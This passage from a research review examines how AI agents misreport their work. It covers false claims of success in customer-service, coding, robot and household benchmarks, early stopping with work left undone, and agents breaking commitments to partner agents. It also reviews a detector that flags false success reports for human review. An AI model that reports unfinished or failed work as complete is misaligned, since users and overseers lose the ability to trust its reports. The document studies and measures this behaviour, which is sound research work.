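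Since the labels came from the wording of the last message, a classifier trained on that message might just relearn the search phrases. When Advani removed the 30 most informative features, the AUROC fell only from 0.940 to 0.939. Training on everything except the last message still gave 0.924, so the signal isn't confined to the labelled text. These figures are higher than 0.83 because the same tasks could appear in both the training and test data.

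The AppWorld detector avoids the problem completely, because it uses only information about which functions the agent called. It scored 0.95 at telling false successes from honest failures, but that isn't much use to a company, which could tell them apart by reading the "success" or "fail" field. The result does show a difference in behaviour, as agents that falsely claimed success had often read data repeatedly without changing anything, while agents that admitted failure had often retried an order several times.

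The classifiers may have learned, in part, which requests tend to go wrong. When Advani trained them on the airline and tested them on the shop, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to 0.66–0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, the simplest classifier's score recovered to 0.79–0.83.

If a company flags the most suspicious 10 percent of runs for human review, the customer-service detector finds 72 percent of the false successes, and half of its alarms are false. With 10,000 reports of success, 700 of them false, reviewers would read 1,000 runs, find about 500 false successes and miss about 200. Advani's comparison of this 72 percent with the best judge's 13 percent is unfair, because the published error rates imply that false successes were about 7 percent of the detector's runs and about 45 percent of the judge's. At 45 percent, even a perfect judge that flags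 10 percent of its runs can find only about 22 percent of the false successes. The AUROC doesn't depend on this mix, so the better comparison is 0.83 for the detector against 0.64 for the judge.

### Where false reports come from

Agents seem to send many false reports in good faith after checking the wrong thing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to update a pull request, a proposed change that other developers can review. The agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed its work to a different branch, so the pull request was never updated. Another agent changed a form and saw the program build correctly, but the page in question used separate controls that the agent hadn't touched.

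*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests why this happens. An agent working in business software gets an error message when it misspells a field name, but not when it makes a poor business decision. The agent in that study almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, mediocre or wrong. If training rewards a model for code that runs and passes its tests, the model may learn to treat a job as finished once the code runs.

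Agents also overestimate their work when someone asks them directly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 solved between 22 and 35 percent of a set of coding tasks, but their estimates of their success were consistently too high. An agent that uses such estimates in the earlier stopping calculation will skip checks that it should run.

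### Stopping early on long jobs

On long jobs, agents often stop with most of the work undone, well before they reach their limits. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol submitted its final answer after processing 11 of the 81 pages required by a document task, having used 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool attempts. Of its 855 failed runs in the main test, 746 ended with an answer it chose to submit.

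*BABA-Bench* (2026) gives agents long cases in which they act on behalf of a patient. In 71 percent of the 1,053 incomplete runs, the agent ended the run with required work unfinished, and only 219 runs reached the limit on actions. Just 3 percent of the early finishes contained no work at all. Two reviewers who did not know the outcomes found 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion, and 233 of these claims (32 percent) were false. That is far above the 7 percent estimated for customer service, which makes sense because a long case has more parts to miss.

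In *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026), agents chose to stop in 65.6 percent of runs on AutoLab, one of the paper's two sets of long tasks, typically after about a third of the time allowed. Stopping with time left isn't always a mistake, since more work might not be worthwhile. But agents checked the clock in only 10.1 percent of runs, so few can have been weighing the remaining time against the likely gain. They tended to stop soon after submitting work, whether or not they had recently been improving. The last submission before a stop was a new best only 26 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the other submissions in the same runs. In 86.7 percent of the stops, agents claimed in their final message that the work was complete.

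*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* likewise attributes many voluntary early exits to poor self-checking. A harness can prevent an agent from stopping without evidence. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), this reduced unsupported early stops from 40 of 66 runs to none.

### Reaching the goal without reporting it

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks in their simulated homes. The agent sees one camera image per step and isn't told whether its last action worked. It has to finish with a report, which a program compares with the true state of the room.

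| Model | Reached the goal | Reached it and reported correctly | Share of reached goals reported correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 98% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 92% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 84% |

Doubao and InternVL reached the goal almost equally often, but Doubao got credit for more than twice as many tasks. InternVL never reported success in 201 of the 399 episodes where it reached the goal. After switching on a lamp, for example, it usually kept moving around the house until it ran out of steps. When agents reported correctly, they did so within about two steps of reaching the goal, so an agent that didn't recognise success quickly tended to miss it altogether.

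Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4 had the opposite problem. Claude Sonnet 4 gave false reports in 69.9 percent of all episodes, and GPT-5.4 did so in 54.0 percent. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, 65 to 88 percent of false success reports came at zero progress, meaning the agent had neither moved closer to the object nor changed anything that mattered. False success reports from agents that had nearly finished and misjudged the last step were rare.

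Better information about actions helped only some models. In a second experiment, the agent was told after each action whether something had blocked its path or the object was out of reach, but not whether it had reached the goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose by 13.9 points, and it correctly reported finishing in nearly all of the additional successes. InternVL's results hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its overall score rose by only 0.9, partly because it more often ran out of steps without reporting.

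### True and false claims by newer models

Most of the models in these studies are at least several months behind the current ones. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, such as stacking bowls or hanging up a mug. Claude Opus 5 ran in both the benchmark's own harness and Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex. Each agent tried every task three times. The agent controls the robot by calling functions or writing short programs, and ends the attempt by claiming success or failure. A hidden program then checks the result.

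| Outcome of 75 attempts | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | Claude Opus 5, benchmark's harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, claimed success | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Succeeded, claimed failure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Succeeded, no claim | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Failed, claimed failure | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Failed, claimed success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Failed, no claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |

GPT-6 Astra was wrong in 3 of the 57 cases (5 percent) where it claimed success. Claude Opus 5 was wrong in 27 percent of such cases in both harnesses. Among failed attempts that ended with a claim of success or failure, GPT-6 Astra reported the failure in 14 of 17, and Claude Opus 5 in about half, again in both harnesses. These numbers are small, and part of GPT-6 Astra's advantage could come from Codex or from chance.

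Claude Opus 5 gave fewer correct reports in Claude Code mainly because it ran out of tool calls or simulated time more often. A missing claim can't count as a misjudgement if the agent was still working when it hit the limit. Claude Sonnet 5 made no claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, and 69 of those 70 hit a limit. But Claude Opus 5 succeeded without making a claim in four attempts, and these were missed stops because the job was already done when time ran out.

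### Progress reports that control the run

Many harnesses use the model's own signals to help decide whether a run continues, so a wrong report can end the work as well as mislead a reader. Wang and colleagues had agents in the telecom tasks label every message to the customer with the stage of the work: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done or complete. To determine the correct label, the researchers replayed the conversation up to that message and read the system's state.

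| Model | Correct before acting | Correct partway through | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 91–99% | 6–12% | 87–89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 nearly always gave the wrong label partway through. In the five models that did worst at this point, 82 to 90 percent of the wrong labels were for a stage the agent had already left, and the rest were for completion, which it had not yet reached. GPT-6 Astra was always right partway through, but after completion it often reported that work remained. Some of these errors may come from a different interpretation of "complete". A few tasks end correctly when the agent passes the customer to a human, even though the customer's problem is still unsolved. In other cases, GPT-6 Astra may have been waiting for the customer to confirm that everything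 worked.

The last two rows count labels that a strict program would have missed, because both models wrapped their messages in extra formatting that Wang and colleagues had to remove first. Without that step, GPT-6 Astra scored zero at every stage.

Reports of completion also depended on who was responsible for the remaining work. In scripted two-step tasks, Wang and colleagues removed the tool for the second step and told the model that another system would do that step. False reports of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent across nine models. A model could reasonably have meant that it had nothing left to do. But a harness that ends the whole job on that signal would leave the second step undone, just as the shop could stay broken after two agents had each finished their share.

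In a separate set of runs where models had wrongly reported completion, Wang and colleagues repeated the same question 820 times, and the models repeated the wrong answer every time. A second check of this kind has no value under the stopping calculation.

Wang and colleagues then used the label to determine when a run ended: the harness stopped the run when the model reported completion or omitted the label. In the comparison version, which had no labels, the run went back to the user whenever the model replied without calling a tool. Eight models each attempted 12 scenarios six times in each version. They completed 40.8 percent of the runs with the label and 53.8 percent without it.

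False reports of completion ended only 1.6 percent of the labelled runs, while missing labels ended 22.7 percent, usually when the model had asked the user for a detail. One small model, Qwen3.5-35B, left out the label in 69 of its 72 runs. Without that model, the difference between the two versions shrinks from 13 points to about 5. Some of the difference may also come from the labelling instructions, which only one version had.

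In a third version, the harness used the system's state instead of the model's reports to determine whether the task was finished. This change alone did not improve the completion rate, which was 40.8 percent, because many runs stalled while the model waited for details from a user who had nothing to add. When the follow-up message also let the model use default values, the rate rose to 81.1 percent.

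## Tests of adapting when conditions change

A sound plan can still fail if the environment differs from what the agent assumed. In the price job, for example, the new database might turn out to be read-only.

### The steps in adapting

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has to count the log lines that contain the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. The researchers had changed the log files' text encoding to put a zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search returns zero for all three words. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini noticed that the zeros were suspicious, diagnosed the cause by inspecting the raw bytes, decoded the files before searching again, and got the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In another run, the stronger GPT-5.5 also noticed the suspicious zeros, but it repeated the search and concluded that the words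 weren't there.

In this example the files had already changed when the agent started, but nobody had told it. An agent can guard against this by checking its assumptions before it acts. Conditions can also change partway through a task, so something the agent checked correctly an hour ago may no longer be true. The agent therefore also has to judge when to check again.

Changes also differ in how visible they are. *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a change "loud" if the agent is notified of it, "silent" if the agent can discover it only by using its tools, and "partial" if the agent sees some of it and has to investigate the rest. The paper also separates changes to the task from changes to the plan. If a user moves a meeting from 15:30 to 16:00, the task has changed. If the meeting room becomes unavailable, only the plan has to change, and the agent needs to find another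 room but has no permission to move the meeting.

### Breaking an assumption on purpose

Singh and colleagues built their tests with AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), a procedure that adds an undisclosed change to ordinary command-line tasks. GPT-5.5 carries out most of the procedure. For example, an agent might have to produce a report, which a successful run saves in a folder called /workspace.

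1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. The task is usable only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and lists what they relied on that the instructions don't guarantee, such as being able to write to /workspace.
3. It breaks one of these assumptions, here by making the folder read-only, and writes a new solution that copes with the change. The instructions and the pass conditions stay the same.
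4. The procedure runs both solutions in the changed environment and discards the change unless the old solution fails and the new one works.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times without knowing about the change. At least one attempt must succeed, every successful attempt must have dealt with the change, and no attempt may have cheated.

The fourth step is the most important because an agent can pass without adapting if the old solution still works, and even an agent that can adapt will fail if no solution works.

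Singh and colleagues then compare pass rates on three versions of each task: the original (P<sub>base</sub>), the changed version (P<sub>novel</sub>), and the changed version with a sentence in the instructions that discloses the change but not how to deal with it (P<sub>disc</sub>).

$$\Delta_{\text{adapt}} = P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{disc}} = P_{\text{disc}} - P_{\text{novel}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{rec}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{disc}}}{\Delta_{\text{adapt}}}$$

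The first quantity is the *adaptation gap*, the second is the gain from disclosure, and the third is the fraction of the gap that disclosure recovers. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 97.0 percent of the originals and 74.5 percent of the changed versions, a gap of 22.5 points. Disclosure recovered 71.7 percent of the gap for the average model. If it did the same for GPT-5.5, the model would gain about 16 points and solve about 91 percent of the changed versions.

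### How much the changes cost

Seven models attempted each task five times in the same harness. The tasks came in pairs, with 140 pairs from the Endless Terminals collection, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Endless Terminals, original | Endless Terminals, changed | Gap | Gap on TB-Lite | Gap on Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 21.5 | 9.1 |
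| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 25.5 | 29.3 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 25.3 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 20.8 | 12.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 35.1 | 14.7 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 31.7 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 22.1 | 14.3 |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 | 26.0 | 16.5 |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in all three sets. The models with the best original scores mostly had smaller drops, with some clear exceptions. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5 points on the original Endless Terminals tasks but trailed it by 12 on the changed ones. A company choosing between the two on the original score alone would pick the model that adapts less well to changed conditions.

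The gap can also make a weak model look adaptable, because a model that rarely succeeds has few successes to lose. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 fell from 21.1 to 6.9 percent, and GPT-5.4-mini fell from 75.9 to 46.6 percent. Mistral-Large-3's gap was about half as large, but it lost two-thirds of its successes, while GPT-5.4-mini lost 39 percent.

### Where adaptation breaks down

Disclosure recovered between 59.2 and 82.1 percent of the gap, depending on the model. It would be natural to conclude that agents mostly fail to notice changes, but the trajectories point to a later step. Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label how far each run got on the changed Endless Terminals tasks:

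| Step reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something was unexpected | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the change | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised its approach in a way that removed the obstacle | 77.5% | 47.1% |

Both models noticed a change equally often, but Grok-4.20 worked out what had changed much less often. Disclosure probably helps so much because it both warns the agent of a change and identifies it. An agent that reads "the command nohup is blocked" at the beginning doesn't have to work out why its server won't start. In a task with that change, one GPT-5.4-mini run read the error log, identified nohup as the problem and started the server without it. Another run by the same model kept using nohup and never got a working server. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7 percent of its runs, compared with 9.8 percent for GPT-5.5.

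Diagnosis explains only part of the difference between the two models. After diagnosing the change, GPT-5.5 solved 96 percent of the tasks and Grok-4.20 solved 61 percent. At that rate, if Grok-4.20 had diagnosed the change as often as GPT-5.5, its overall success rate would have risen from about 34 percent to 48 percent, still well below GPT-5.5's 75 percent. Much of the remaining difference is probably because Grok-4.20 is weaker at these tasks in general, since it also failed more than a quarter of the original ones.

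Some changes stay hidden until the agent checks its finished work. In one task, an agent had to build a login service, but a setting in the environment made the service crash on startup. One GPT-5.5 run launched the service, read the error and fixed the problem. Another confirmed only that the program file existed before declaring the work complete, and the service failed all ten tests. Launching the service would have prevented both the false success and the failure to adapt.

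More reasoning helped two of the three models that Singh and colleagues tested at several effort levels. Going from low to high effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate on the changed tasks from 41.5 to 61.9 percent and GPT-OSS-120B's from 22.2 to 35.3 percent. Both models improved less on the original tasks, so the gap between their scores on the original and changed tasks shrank. Kimi-2.6 did best on the changed tasks at medium effort (74.7 percent) and fell to 70.8 percent at high effort.

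Reasoning effort also complicates the comparison of GPT-5.5 with Grok-4.20, because GPT-5.5 ran at high effort and Grok-4.20 ran with reasoning off. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without reasoning, yet it had the smallest gap on Endless Terminals, so a model can adapt well without long deliberation between actions.

### How the choice of tasks shapes the gap

AGNI keeps only changes that break the old solution. Most everyday changes to a company's systems probably don't, so the average gap of 30.7 points overstates the loss to expect from them. If one change in ten broke the usual approach, and those changes were as hard as the ones in the test, the pass rate would fall by only about 3 points on average.

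Selecting by solver success works in the other direction, because it removes the hardest changes. If GPT-5.5 has a chance *p* of solving a changed task, the chance that at least one of its eight attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^8$$

A task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time has a 99.6 percent chance of passing this filter, while one it solves 5 percent of the time has only a 34 percent chance. A task it can never solve is excluded, even if another model could solve it. This favors GPT-5.5 over other models. But the changes target assumptions from GPT-5.5's own runs, which could put it at a disadvantage. That effect is probably small, because the other models also used the changed part of the environment in more than 90 percent of their runs.

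Singh and colleagues also chose the final tasks to cover small, medium and large drops in performance, so the average gap partly reflects that choice. They measured those drops with two models, including GPT-5.4-mini, so GPT-5.4-mini's gap may depend more on the selection than other models' gaps do. Comparisons between the remaining models are more trustworthy than the size of any gap, because those models all faced the same tasks.

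AGNI gives an agent credit only for finishing the original task without help, which can penalize the right response. In the read-only folder example, Singh and colleagues suggest that the agent could adapt by restoring write access. That is fine for a folder in a test environment, but with the read-only database in the price job, the right response may be to stop and ask, which AGNI would count as a failure. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a successful strategy can violate operational constraints and that evaluations should also examine how the agent got its result.

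### A rule that changes without notice

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice when something they have learned stops being true. In each of the 256 episodes, the agent does a job such as production scheduling. It sees cases described by eight numbers and chooses one of four actions for each, from leaving the schedule alone to moving the work to another production line. A hidden rule determines how good each action is, based on only three of the eight numbers.

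The agent works through 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, it can invent cases, called probes, and see how well every action would do. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. One of the three relevant numbers is replaced by another, and the effect of a second reverses. The agent knows in general terms what kinds of rule are possible, but not whether or when the rule will change. It can detect a change by probing again or by noticing that its actions have started to earn less.

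The main score gives partial credit for near misses and adjusts for luck:

$$\text{Calibrated accuracy} = \frac{\bar p - \bar b}{1-\bar b}$$

Here p̄ is the average quality of the agent's choices, where the worst available action gets 0 and the best gets 1, and b̄ is the average for random choices. If random choices average 0.45 and the agent averages 0.80, its score is (0.80 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.45), or about 64 percent.

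Wang and colleagues compared the default setting with three variations. In the first, the rule never changes. In the second, the rule still changes, but the agent can see all its past cases and results, which the default setting hides. In the third, the agent has to probe before every batch.

| Model | Default | Rule never changes | Past cases visible | Forced to probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3% | – | – | – |
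| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 62.5% | 66.6% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9% | 67.6% | 70.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 50.6% | 33.8% | 38.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 41.1% | 51.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6% | 22.8% | 36.5% | 22.0% |

Two smaller models scored 12.3 and 8.1 percent in the default setting. Across the seven models that ran in every setting, keeping the rule fixed added 5.3 points on average, and leaving past cases visible added 10.3. So the agents had at least as much trouble gathering good evidence as coping with the change. Forcing them to probe more didn't help on average, and GPT-6 Sol's score fell by 8 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agents chose uninformative probes, but didn't measure probe quality directly.

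Old evidence can also mislead an agent. Qwen3.8-27B did worse when it had access to its past cases, and in that setting it almost never repeated an earlier probe. It seems to have relied on results that were out of date after the change.

The six models in the table lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change, and in the last two batches they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier levels. GPT-6 Sol's nearly identical scores with and without a change are therefore surprising. Wang and colleagues say its default score was already near what it could achieve with a fixed rule, but a model that loses accuracy halfway through ought to score higher when nothing changes. Some of the similarity may be due to chance.

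Agents were much better at spotting that a new number mattered than at spotting that an old one had reversed. Across all eight models, they identified 33.5 percent of the replacements and 10.8 percent of the reversals. The scoring accounts for some of this difference, because a reversal counts only if the agent had the direction right both before and after. But one GPT-6 Sol episode suggests that agents also hold on to old beliefs against their own evidence. In this scheduling job, a rising production rate at first called for weaker action and later for stronger action. After the change, GPT-6 Sol ran two probes that differed only in this number:

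| Change in production rate | Value of switching the order of work | Value of authorising overtime |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (−1) | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| Rising (+1) | 0.51 | 0.12 |

Overtime, the stronger action, became more valuable as the rate rose, so the effect had reversed. GPT-6 Sol had evidence of the reversal but still reported the old direction at the end of the episode. In the next batch, it chose the strongest action for a case with a sharply falling rate and earned −0.33. Switching the order of work would have earned 0.5.

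Across all models, the agent described the rule in exactly the same way before and after the change in 36.3 percent of episodes, and for GPT-6 Luna the figure was 65.6 percent. These agents often failed to notice the change, while Grok-4.20 in the AGNI tests usually noticed and failed later. A changed rule may be harder to notice than a blocked command because it produces no error message and only makes familiar decisions less rewarding.

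### Events that arrive during the task

*LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in simulations of six real cities, where traffic, weather and opening hours can change as a simulated clock runs. For example, an agent that has chosen a restaurant for a group dinner might have to reconsider because the restaurant has become unavailable and another has extended its hours. Zhou and colleagues ran 149 tasks in three versions: with no changes, with events that affect the task, and with both relevant and unrelated events.

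| Model | Nothing changes | Relevant events | Relevant and unrelated events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.2% | 14.1% | 13.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.8% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21.5% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Average of nine models | 19.1% | 5.7% | 4.0% |

These tasks were hard even when nothing changed, and 1.3 percent is just two tasks, so small differences in the last two columns mean little. The grader for the changing versions can also consider whether the agent rechecked its decision, so stricter grading may explain part of the drop. The drop is still large for every model, and Gemini 3.7 Flash clearly kept more of its performance than the others.

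The agents did most of their checking too early. They made between 72 and 95 percent of their queries in the first third of the available time, much like the bold agents in Kinny and Georgeff's experiments, which rarely reconsidered a plan. Only 20.6 percent of runs that reached a relevant event included a later query about what the event had affected. Gemini 3.7 Flash made three times as many queries as GPT-5.6 Sol, but across all the runs, agents that made more queries didn't consistently see more of the relevant events.

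Zhou and colleagues also told three of the models about every relevant event directly. These models' average success was 21.9 percent when nothing changed and 7.2 percent when relevant events occurred, but it rose to 16.3 percent when they were told about the events. By AGNI's formula, disclosure recovered 62 percent of the gap, fairly close to the 71.7 percent in the command-line tests. However, knowing about a change wasn't always enough. Even when the agent had seen all the relevant events for itself, it decided correctly in only 43.1 percent of runs. In 36.4 percent, it described the events correctly but still decided wrongly.

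*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can revise their work separately from whether they notice a change, by telling them about the change. Fifteen open-weight models attempted 24 tasks, such as planning a rail trip or reviewing expenses, once with the final information from the start and once with an outdated item that the system corrected when the agent first used it. In 52 of the 360 pairs of runs, the agent succeeded with the final information but failed when the correction came midway. In 20 pairs, the reverse happened. A late correction shouldn't make a task easier, and each version was run only once, so those 20 suggest how much results vary by chance, and a similar number of the 52 failures may be chance too. The net loss was 32 pairs, which lowered the success rate by about 9 percentage points.

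The same models did far worse when an operation failed and the environment didn't report the failure clearly. In 12 of the tasks, an operation such as a booking returned an ambiguous status the first time the agent tried it. When the operation had in fact worked, agents completed 67 of 180 runs, about the same as the 70 of 180 with a normal reply. When it hadn't worked, they completed only 14. In 235 of the 310 runs where the ambiguous reply appeared, the agent neither successfully checked the result nor successfully repeated the operation. The agents therefore seemed resilient when the operation had worked mostly because they carried on as if it had.

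### When the plan should stay the same

Good adaptation also means leaving a plan alone when new information doesn't affect it. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives a main agent several helper agents whose results arrive while it is still working. In one task, an old price offer arrives after the agent has saved a new agreement for $42, and the agent should ignore the offer. In another, a helper's completion message arrives twice, and the agent shouldn't redo the work.

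Zeng and colleagues score each response from 0 to 100, with half the marks for how the agent handled the new result and half for the final outcome. Across nine agents and 200 tasks, the average was 32.6, and the best agent, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 45.1. Prepared solutions scored above 96, so the tasks were feasible. Agents averaged only 8.6 on duplicate messages, compared with 57.5 when a result required them to extend the scope of their work. A run also scored zero if the agent finished before the duplicate arrived, so the low average doesn't necessarily mean that agents redid everything in response.

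Telling three of the agents to rebuild their remaining plan after every result raised their scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points and increased model calls by 7.5 to 10.2 percent. Zeng and colleagues don't report whether the agents followed the instruction, so it isn't clear whether replanning has little benefit or the agents rarely replanned.

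## Tests of coordination between agents

An agent that shares a job also has to cope with other agents' changes. When two agents work on the same system at once, each may rely on something the other is changing, and they may not find out until somebody combines their work.

### Correct parts that don't fit together

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example with a service that looks up prices. One agent makes the service faster by adding a cache, a store of recently read prices that saves a trip to the database. It also changes the existing update function so that changing a price removes the old one from the cache. Meanwhile, a second agent adds a function that changes many prices at once by writing straight to the database. Its copy of the code has no cache, so it has no reason to clear one. Once somebody combines the two changes, the service gives a wrong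 price:

| Step | Price in the database | Price in the cache | Price the service returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer looks up the price | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A bulk update changes it to 80 | 80 | 100 | – |
| A customer looks it up again | 80 | 100 | 100 |

Each agent's code works on its own. The cache depends on a rule that every update must clear the old price, and the second agent never saw that rule.

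Agents that work in parallel usually edit separate copies of the code, and a program such as Git then merges their edits. If two agents have changed the same lines, Git reports a *text conflict* that somebody must resolve. Git compares only text, so it can't detect a *conflict of meaning*, where the edits are in different places but one relies on something the other has changed. The cache and the bulk update merge without warning. A test of the combined code would reveal the fault only if it read a price, changed that price through the bulk update and read it again.

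The success of a pair of agents therefore depends on two things:

$$P(\text{joint success}) = P(\text{both parts work alone}) \times P(\text{they fit together} \mid \text{both work alone})$$

The *coordination gap* is the success rate of one agent given all the work minus the success rate of several agents that share it. Suppose two agents each have an independent 80 percent chance of getting their part right, and correct parts fit together 60 percent of the time. The pair then succeeds 38 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6). A single agent that is equally good at each part, and always makes the parts fit, succeeds 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so the coordination gap is 26 points.

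### Pairs of agents adding features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on 652 tasks from 12 open-source code libraries. In each task, two agents add one feature each, and the features overlap. For example, one agent might change how a program saves images while the other adds a backup step to the same code. Each agent sees only its own feature and works in its own copy of the code, but it can message its partner at any time, and the message appears automatically in the partner's next prompt. The pair succeeds if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

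| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Difference in points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 20.2 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 21.3 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 22.2 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 21.6% | 13.3% | 8.3 | 38% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6.3% | 4.6% | 1.7 | 27% |
| All five | 31.9% | 17.1% | 14.8 | 46% |

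The paper gives two inconsistent summaries of these results. The abstract says that the success rate of pairs is 30 percent lower on average, while the main text says that pairs using the best models succeed on about 25 percent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. The underlying counts are closer to the second summary. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 had slightly more than half as many successes as single agents, and across all five models pairs had 46 percent fewer. Weighting every difficulty level equally reduces that drop to 41 percent, and no obvious way of averaging the counts gives 30 percent.

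Some agents spent as much as a fifth of their steps on messages, which helped mainly by preventing text conflicts that software could have resolved afterwards. With an ordinary Git merge, GPT-5 pairs solved 13.9 percent of the tasks without messages and 20.4 percent with them. Khatua and colleagues also had software try to resolve the conflicts, first by keeping both agents' lines and then with a small language model trained for the purpose. After that, GPT-5 pairs solved 27.9 percent of the tasks with or without messages.

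One pair failed after neither agent noticed that they disagreed about a default setting. Each agent had to add an option to the same function, which groups items. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. One of the options controlled whether "CA" and "ca" count as different values, and it should have been off by default. The first agent wrote it that way. The second agent added both options to its own copy and told its partner that this one was on by default.

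Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and traced them to three causes:

- In 42 percent, an agent had wrong beliefs about its partner. The partner had clearly said what it was doing, but the agent carried on as if that work didn't exist.
- In 32 percent, an agent broke a commitment. One promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code contained no such check.
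- In 26 percent, the messages themselves were poor. One agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never got an answer.

A broken commitment of this kind is much like a false success, except that the report goes to another agent, which may build on work that doesn't exist. Levesque and colleagues thought a partner in a joint goal should be prepared to show that it had done its part. An agent in CooperBench can't inspect its partner's copy of the code, so it would need evidence it can check, such as the changed code pasted into a message.

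On 46 of the easier tasks, adding agents lowered the success rate from 68.6 percent with two to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Some decline is inevitable, because each extra agent brings an extra feature that has to work. The two-agent result would make sense if each agent had an independent 83 percent chance of delivering a part that fits. At that rate, three agents would succeed 57 percent of the time and four 47 percent. The actual decline was steeper, perhaps because each new agent can clash with all the others.

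### Newer models and a lead agent

The gap has narrowed for at least one newer model. The makers of CooperBench later released results for GPT-5.5, which Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, compared on all 652 tasks and on the 469 that they considered valid:

| GPT-5.5 | All tasks | Valid tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, both features | 55.5% | 66.3% |
| Two equal agents | 50.5% | 59.1% |
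| A lead agent and a second member | 61.8% | 74.4% |

Du and colleagues excluded 183 tasks whose tests required something that the instructions left open or contradicted. In one task, a setting was named "compress" in the instructions but "compression" in the hidden tests. Such faults lower everyone's score, so excluding these tasks widens the gap slightly, from 5 points to 7, still far below the 20 points for GPT-5. But the GPT-5.5 agents could also fetch each other's code through Git, so the smaller gap may not be due to the model alone.

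That access created a new way to fail. CooperBench (2026), the benchmark makers' own report on these runs, describes pairs that copied from each other until both had the same version, which contained only one of the two features. A lead agent turned most text conflicts into working code, but when its merge was faulty, the whole task usually failed.

The gap between single agents and pairs doesn't always narrow. On 47 valid tasks, one Claude Opus 4.6 agent solved 26, while two working as equals solved 13. When the harness enforced shared rules, the pair solved 28.

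### Conflicts of meaning in isolation

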